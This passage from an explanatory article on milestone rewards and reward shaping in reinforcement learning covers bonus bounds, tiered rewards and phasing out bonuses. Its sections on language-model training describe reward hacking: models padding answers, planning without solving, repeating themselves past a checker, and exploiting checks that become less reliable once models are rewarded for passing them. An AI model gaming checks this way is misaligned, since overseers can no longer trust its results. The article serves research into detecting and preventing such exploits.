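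Desai and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds, because the audit can't detect an exploit that leaves no trace. The finding that no exploit succeeded is limited in the same way, since an exploit that escaped both the audit and the checks would count as a legitimate success. The benchmark also scored only the finished work and gave no milestone rewards, so it shows that agents look for shortcuts on long tasks but doesn't show that milestone rewards cause this.

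A low success rate would be less reassuring in training, because GRPO gives a successful attempt more credit when fewer other attempts succeed. If one of eight attempts succeeds by cheating and the other seven fail, GRPO gives every action in that attempt a credit of about 2.6.

### New weaknesses or better detection?

One argument against intermediate rewards is that each one gives a model something new to exploit. The training results above support this, since models that earned step scores learned to pad their responses, to plan without solving the problem, or to say nothing. None of these behaviors would have earned a reward if only correct answers were rewarded.

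Final checks also have gaps, and checking the steps can close some of them. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists correct answers reached through faulty reasoning as a common form of reward hacking. A check of only the final answer would reward them in full. Desai and colleagues cite a study that found exploitable checks in more than 15% of tasks across five major benchmarks for agents that use a command line.

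However, a step-level check catches only the shortcuts it can recognise. Cheng and colleagues describe a run that used both process rewards and answer checks. At update 361, the model began to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted, and training collapsed within five updates. The process reward model didn't penalise the repetition because its training data contained no examples of it. When the researchers stopped rewarding solutions that a separate measure flagged as repetitive, the model learned to repeat itself in ways the measure missed.

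The reliability of a step-level check therefore depends largely on whether the model earns rewards for passing it. Desai and colleagues note that inspecting an agent's reasoning and actions catches exploits that final checks miss, but becomes less reliable when training rewards the agent for passing the inspection. A check that only alerts the researchers puts less pressure on the model to evade it.

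Posterior-GRPO, a method for training models to write code, rewards good reasoning only if the finished program runs successfully, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. A model therefore can't collect rewards for reasoning that doesn't produce a working program, although it might still pad a successful solution. But good steps in a failed attempt also go unrewarded, so the method loses the main benefit of milestone rewards on tasks that the model can't yet complete.

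## How should milestones be chosen and paid for?

A good milestone is a step the agent must take to finish the task, detected by a check that nothing else can satisfy. The designer still has to decide how to reward it, because even a bonus for a necessary step can encourage the agent to take it in the wrong way. The designer can give the bonus once per episode, take it back later, keep it small, phase it out or rank states in tiers, but each method has a drawback.

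### Four questions about a milestone

Four questions cover most of the failures in mazes, robots and language models. Is the milestone on every successful path? Can the agent undo it? Can the agent reach it in a way that blocks the goal? Can the agent pass the check without making the progress the check is meant to detect?

Suppose the room in the key-and-door task also contains a decoy key that opens nothing. The agent can carry one key at a time and can drop it. The door stays open once opened.

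| Event that earns the bonus | On every successful path? | Can the agent undo it? | Can it block the exit? | Can the check pass without progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up any key | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, with the decoy |
| Picking up the right key | Yes | Yes | No | Not if the check identifies the key |
| Opening the door | Yes | No | No | Not if the check inspects the door |

"Picking up any key" passes the first question, since the agent can't leave without a key. But an agent that takes the decoy first uses up the one-time bonus, so it gets no bonus for then finding the right key.

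A separate bonus of 2 for each key can make picking up the decoy part of the best policy, as with the spare key earlier. With γ at 0.9, the ten-action route in the first example has a discounted return of 6.68, including its two bonuses. Suppose the agent can pick up the decoy on the way with its second action, and that picking it up and dropping it delays all other rewards by two steps. The return is then 1.8 + 0.81 × 6.68 = 7.21, so the agent should stop for the decoy.

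The answers also depend on the environment's rules. If the agent couldn't drop a key, taking the decoy would block the exit for the rest of the episode.

A designer who knows which key fits the door can reward only that key. Otherwise, it is safer to reward only opening the door, but the agent then has to find a longer sequence of actions before it gets any reward. If the agent chooses at random among five actions, it has a one in 125 chance of producing the three actions that lead to the right key, but only a one in 15,625 chance of producing the first six actions of the direct route.

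### Finding milestones automatically

In an unfamiliar environment, the designer may not know what the bottlenecks are, such as keys and doors. One common way to find them is to compare successful attempts with failed ones. *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) describes this as looking for states that are on many successful paths but are seldom visited in failed attempts. MileGPO's reliability weights use the same idea.

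This comparison needs some successes. If an agent takes the right key in 300 of 1,000 attempts and the decoy in 400, but never reaches the exit, the results can't show which key matters. Molinghen and Lenaerts rule out this approach for their laser-blocking game because the algorithms they tested never completed it. The approach therefore fails where an agent most needs milestones, unless the designer can supply successes, for example by using a human demonstration or starting some attempts near the exit.

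Other methods don't need successes because they build a map of the states the agent has visited. Two rooms joined by a door appear on this map as two dense clusters with a single link between them, and an algorithm can find the link by looking for the easiest place to cut the map in two. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version by Şimşek and Barto that uses betweenness centrality, a measure of how many shortest routes between other states pass through a given state. A state is a good candidate for a milestone if its betweenness is much higher than that of every state within a few steps.

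A map of visited states can't show what lies behind a door the agent has never opened. It also doesn't show which bottlenecks lead to the goal, so the door to a large storeroom may look as important as the door to the exit. In highly random environments, the map may be inaccurate, according to *Subgoal Discovery Using a Free Energy Paradigm and State Aggregations* (2024).

These methods also struggle when several agents act together. Molinghen and Lenaerts tested one of them on a simple map with a single bottleneck, using a million steps of random exploration. It found the bottleneck clearly with one agent and less clearly with two, but missed it with three or more. Computing time grew exponentially with the number of agents. The researchers attribute the failure to the number of possible joint states, which grows so fast that the agents rarely see the same one twice.

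Even if the designer knows the subtasks, the program may have to work out their order. Han and colleagues warn that when an agent has explored too little, an automaton inferred from its attempts can be wrong or incomplete, and the agent may then learn a poor policy or none. Instead of inferring an automaton, their method uses one policy to choose the next subtask based on the exact sequence completed so far, and another that learns to carry it out. The method learned from less experience than earlier methods on all but the simplest of the eight tasks.

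A language model can propose milestones without seeing any attempts, although the MiRA experiments showed that plausible subgoals aren't always necessary. It can also write programs that check whether a subtask is complete, as in *SEES* (2026), which trains robot policies in simulation. The model writes each check from the instruction, the names of the relevant objects and the simulator's documentation. *SEES* discards any starting state that already passes the check, so the robot can't earn the reward without doing anything. It also compares the generated checks with the simulator's official ones, which could reveal errors like the one behind the flipped brick.

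### Paying once or taking the bonus back

Rewarding a milestone only the first time the agent reaches it stops the agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly, and *SEES* rewards each subtask this way. But the agent keeps the bonus, so it can still benefit from detours and unreliable shortcuts.

Potential-based shaping removes both problems by taking the bonus back, but the agent then gets no lasting credit for partial progress. *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks* (2021) gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same and reports substantially faster learning.

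The potential can also depend on time. *STO-RL* (2026), which learns from recorded attempts, has a language model list subgoals in order and uses the potential −(t/T)/k, where *t* is the current step, *T* is the maximum episode length and *k* rises as the agent passes subgoals. The potential falls slowly while the agent makes no progress and jumps when it reaches a subgoal. *STO-RL* justifies this by claiming that an optimal policy should reach every subgoal as early as possible, which isn't true in general. In the earlier example with two working keys, the agent reached the exit sooner by taking the further key. Correct potential-based shaping would still leave the further key optimal, but it could make the agent slower to discover this.

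A hierarchical agent can also keep bonuses out of the task reward. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes agents that learn separate skills, each with its own internal reward. A robot's grasping skill might earn a reward for holding an object, while a higher-level policy learns when grasping is useful for the task. If only the task reward trains the higher-level policy, the grasping bonus doesn't encourage that policy to choose grasping for its own sake. But the grasping skill can still learn a grip unsuitable for the next step, and the designer has to train two levels instead of one.

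### How small is small enough?

Keeping bonuses small limits the harm they can do. The following bound, derived here rather than taken from a published source, shows by how much. Suppose there is no discounting, the only task reward is B for reaching the goal, and an agent can collect at most M in bonuses per episode. Let p* be the highest success rate that any policy can achieve, and let *p* be the success rate of the policy that is best for the combined reward. On average, these two policies collect m* and *m* in bonuses. The second policy has the higher combined reward, or at least an equal one, so

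Bp + m ≥ Bp* + m*.

Rearranging gives p* − p ≤ (m − m*)/B. Since *m* can't exceed M and m* can't be negative,

p* − p ≤ M/B.

With bonuses of 2 each for the key and the door, M is 4. If the exit is worth 10, the success rate can fall by up to 40 percentage points. In the worst case, one policy always reaches the exit without collecting any bonus, for a total of 10. Another collects both bonuses but reaches the exit only slightly more than 60% of the time, for a total just above 10.

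The limit is much tighter if all the bonuses are for mandatory milestones. The most successful policy then collects every bonus whenever it succeeds, so m* is at least p*M and the bound becomes

p* − p ≤ (1 − p*)M/B.

If the best possible success rate is 90%, bonuses of 4 can lower the success rate by at most 4 percentage points, rather than 40. If some policy always succeeds, the bonuses can't lower it at all. Adding a bonus of 2 for the decoy key would raise the maximum loss by 20 points, because the most successful policy may never collect that bonus. Removing an optional bonus can therefore protect the success rate more than shrinking several mandatory ones.

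*InfoFlow* (2025), a method for training language models to answer complex questions by searching, uses rewards that fit the simple bound. It divides each question into subgoals, such as finding a key name or verifying a fact, with weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies the subgoal reward by 0.3 and adds it to a reward of 1 for the correct answer. The best policy under this combined reward could therefore answer up to 30 percentage points fewer questions correctly than the most accurate policy. To limit the loss to 5 points, a designer would have to reduce the multiplier to 0.05.

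Such small bonuses may give too little guidance. Errors in a neural network's estimates can obscure a small bonus, and some policy-gradient methods make smaller updates when rewards are smaller. In the MiRA experiments, reducing the bonus weight from 0.3 to 0.1 removed most of the benefit. A table-based learner whose other estimates are all zero, however, will follow a bonus of 0.01 as readily as a bonus of 2.

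The bound also assumes that the agent has learned the best policy for its rewards and doesn't discount. In the earlier example with the cupboard and exit doors, the agent could earn at most 2 in bonuses, so the bound would limit the loss to 20 points. But with discounting and an exit 30 actions away, the best policy under the combined reward never reached the exit. If the agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, M grows with the length of the episode and the bound soon becomes useless.

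### Phasing out the bonuses

A designer can use bonuses early in training and then remove them, so that the agent finishes by learning from the task reward alone. *CompetEvo* (2024) does this for simulated agents that fight each other. The agents earn rewards for basic skills as well as for winning, and the weight on the skill rewards falls gradually to zero, which it usually reaches either halfway through training or at the end. The second schedule leaves no time for training on wins and losses alone, so the agents have less chance to unlearn any bad habits.

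Removing a bonus changes the optimal policy immediately, but the agent may keep its old behavior until it finds something better by exploring. If the designer removes the bonus too early, the agent may forget how to reach the milestone before it has found the goal. No schedule suits every agent. In the travel-planning comparison, a reward that went from dense to sparse gave the best results for the two smaller models and the worst for the largest.

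*Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) trains a main agent on the task reward alone and a helper agent on the task reward plus the bonuses. The helper chooses 95% of the actions at first. Its share then falls, in most versions to zero, to phase out the bonuses' influence. Both agents learn from the same games, with a correction for actions chosen by another policy.

They tested this in µRTS, a simplified strategy game. In the hardest of three tasks, the agent had to defeat an opponent that acted largely at random. The reward with bonuses gave 5 for winning but 7 for every combat unit the agent produced, and smaller amounts for gathering resources and attacking. With bonuses this large, an agent trained on this reward had little incentive to end the game. In a typical game, it built an army and still hadn't won after 6,000 steps, while an agent trained with action guidance was about to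 win after 440.

Huang and Ontañón report that action guidance learned almost as quickly as ordinary shaping on all three tasks. However, it requires training a second agent as a helper, and it works only if the helper sometimes earns the task reward. The main agent sometimes failed to learn anything useful. The researchers suspected this was because so many games gave it no reward, and they addressed it by skipping updates from batches without any reward.

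Another kind of staged reward starts simple and adds requirements later. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*. In the first stage, a mobile robot earned a reward of 100 for reaching its destination and small rewards for progress along a planned path. In the second, it kept those rewards but also had to drive smoothly, hold a target speed and stay near the path. The program switched stages automatically once the policy was doing well according to its own Q-value estimates.

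The researchers compared this two-stage training with training on the full reward from the start, using four random seeds. On 15 standard control tasks, with a penalty for large movements as the added requirement, the two-stage version did as well or better in almost every case. It also got the robot to its destination more often, especially when the added requirements were heavily weighted. Agents trained on the full reward from the start could get stuck satisfying the added requirements without learning the task.

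This result supports learning the main task before adding competing goals. It doesn't show that removing milestone bonuses is safe, because the robot kept its progress rewards throughout. Switching suddenly worked about as well as blending the rewards over 50,000 or 100,000 steps, but the researchers suggest this was because the second reward included the first. Removing a bonus could be more disruptive.

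One of their techniques would still be useful when phasing out bonuses. The program stored both versions of the reward with each recorded step, so it could reuse old experience after the switch. In the robot experiment, deleting that experience made performance much worse.

### Ranking states in tiers

Zhou and colleagues' Tiered Reward method rewards the agent at every step according to the tier of progress it has reached. All the rewards are zero or negative, and they are much less negative in higher tiers. With γ at 0.9, one valid set for the key-and-door task is −11.1 without the key, −1.1 with the key, −0.1 once the door is open and 0 at the exit.

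The gaps have to be this large so that one step in a lower tier costs more than staying in the next tier forever. An agent that held the key forever would lose 1.1/(1 − 0.9), or 11, which is slightly less than the 11.1 it loses in a single step without the key. More generally, if rᵢ is the reward in tier *i*, each reward must satisfy

rᵢ < rᵢ₊₁/(1 − γ).

The agent can't gain by dropping the key and picking it up again, because dropping it returns the agent to a worse tier. The reward depends only on the current state, so the program doesn't need to record which bonuses it has given.

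Zhou and colleagues prove that when rewards have three tiers, for obstacles, ordinary states and goals, the best policy under those rewards is Pareto-optimal. This means no other policy can match or improve on its probabilities of having reached a goal and of having avoided obstacles at every time step, and strictly improve on one of them at some step. The proof relies on the fact that reaching a goal later always earns less and hitting an obstacle later always brings a smaller penalty. A policy that improved on the best one in this way would therefore have a higher return, which is a contradiction.

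Putting the rewards in the right order does not guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy. Zhou and colleagues generated 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid, all ranking lava below ordinary squares and ordinary squares below the goal. 90.5% of the sets led to a policy that was not Pareto-optimal.

But the guarantee doesn't determine which Pareto-optimal policy the agent learns, and that policy may have a low success rate. For example, a policy that reaches the goal 10% of the time and never touches lava and one that reaches the goal 99% of the time and falls into lava 1% of the time can both be Pareto-optimal.

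With more tiers, the guarantee covers progress through all of them, so an early milestone can be worth more than the goal. In the cupboard example, suppose the designer puts every state with an open door in the −0.1 tier. Starting with the key in hand, an agent that opens the cupboard with its second action and stays stuck forever gets a return of −2.9. An agent that opens the far door with its fifth action and reaches the exit with its ninth gets −4.7, so Tiered Reward makes the dead end optimal. With one-time bonuses of 2, the exit route had the higher return, 5.62 against 1.8. The designer can prevent this problem by including only the far door in the higher tier, but a badly chosen milestone is more dangerous with Tiered Reward than with a plain bonus.

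Zhou and colleagues tested Tiered Reward on the four-flag grid that Ng and colleagues used and on three MiniGrid tasks, including one with a key and a door. They compared it with a simple penalty for each step and with potential-based shaping that used the tier rewards as potentials. Tiered Reward learned fastest on the flag grid and gave the best final results on the MiniGrid tasks, with 30 random seeds for each.

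These comparisons didn't include one-time bonuses, so they don't show that tiers are better. The shaping they included was also a weak baseline. Its potentials were negative, which, as noted earlier, can discourage a learner from trying new actions. When initial estimates were zero, agents with this shaping learned far more slowly than agents with a simple step penalty. Higher initial estimates narrowed the gap, but agents with Tiered Reward still learned faster.

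Adding tiers usually helped, but the rewards grow so quickly in magnitude with each tier that they can cause numerical problems. With five tiers and γ at 0.99, one valid set of rewards runs from 0 down to about −5 million. After the program rescales these to between −1 and 0, the second-best tier's reward is about −0.000001, which a neural network can hardly distinguish from zero. In a MiniGrid task with four rooms, five tiers worked best and adding more slowed learning, even though the researchers had lowered γ to 0.5 to reduce the problem.

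### Using a simplified map as the potential

A designer who can outline the task can have a planner calculate the potential. *Learning with Expert Abstractions for Efficient Multi-Task Continuous Control* (Jewett and Saisubramanian, 2025) trained agents on continuous versions of MiniGrid tasks, with a reward only for finishing. An expert supplies a simplified model, such as a grid of squares. The program finds the shortest plan in that model and uses the negative of the plan's remaining length as the potential.

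Under this scheme, the agent earns nothing for picking up a decoy key because doing so doesn't shorten the plan. It gets guidance between milestones, since each square closer to the right key shortens the remaining plan. The policy also receives the next step of the plan as an input, such as the square to move to.

Jewett and Saisubramanian compared a grid model with a coarser one that recorded only which room the agent was in and which objects were nearby. Both were enough to solve the key-and-door task. The coarse model worked poorly in two single-room mazes because it gave the agent almost no information about its progress. Shaping alone nearly matched the full method on the basic key-and-door task, but its success rate fell quickly in larger versions. The full method's success rate stayed near 100% on grids up to 10 by 10, so both rewarding progress and telling the agent its next subgoal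 seem to have mattered. The learning curves average only five training runs.

Most of the effort goes into building a correct model. A naive grid puts both sides of a locked door in the same square, so the model doesn't record which side the agent is on, and the planner may set an impossible subgoal. Jewett and Saisubramanian fixed this by assigning each side of the door to the neighbouring square. They argue that unlimited training would overcome even a very inaccurate model, because potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best. A bad model could still waste much of a limited training run.

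### Measuring success separately

However milestones are rewarded, total reward is a poor measure of whether the agent is doing the task. Freitag and colleagues found that some agents trained on the full reward never learned the task and got most of their score from the added terms. Plotting the task reward separately revealed the failure. Zhou and colleagues trained agents on different rewards but scored them all on MiniGrid's original reward, which depends on whether the agent reaches the goal and how quickly.

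Speed can matter as well as success. A success rate alone would have missed the 24-step detour in the 4-Door maze. Success should also be measured independently of the milestone checks. If the same faulty program is used to assign rewards and evaluate the results, a flipped brick that is wrongly rewarded as lifted will also be recorded as a success.

The designer can also test whether the behaviour holds without the bonuses. This requires saving a copy of the agent and continuing to train it on the task reward alone, with enough exploration for it to find alternatives. Just switching the bonuses off during a test has no effect, because a trained policy's actions depend on its observations, not on the rewards it receives.

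If the 4-Door agents then switched to the 12-step route, the bonuses were probably keeping them on the longer one. If they stayed on the 24-step route, they may not have found the shorter one, so the designer should try more exploration before concluding that the bonuses did no harm. If they stopped reaching the exit, the task reward was probably too weak or too distant to sustain what they had learned. The designer would then need to phase the bonuses out more slowly or keep them in a potential-based form.
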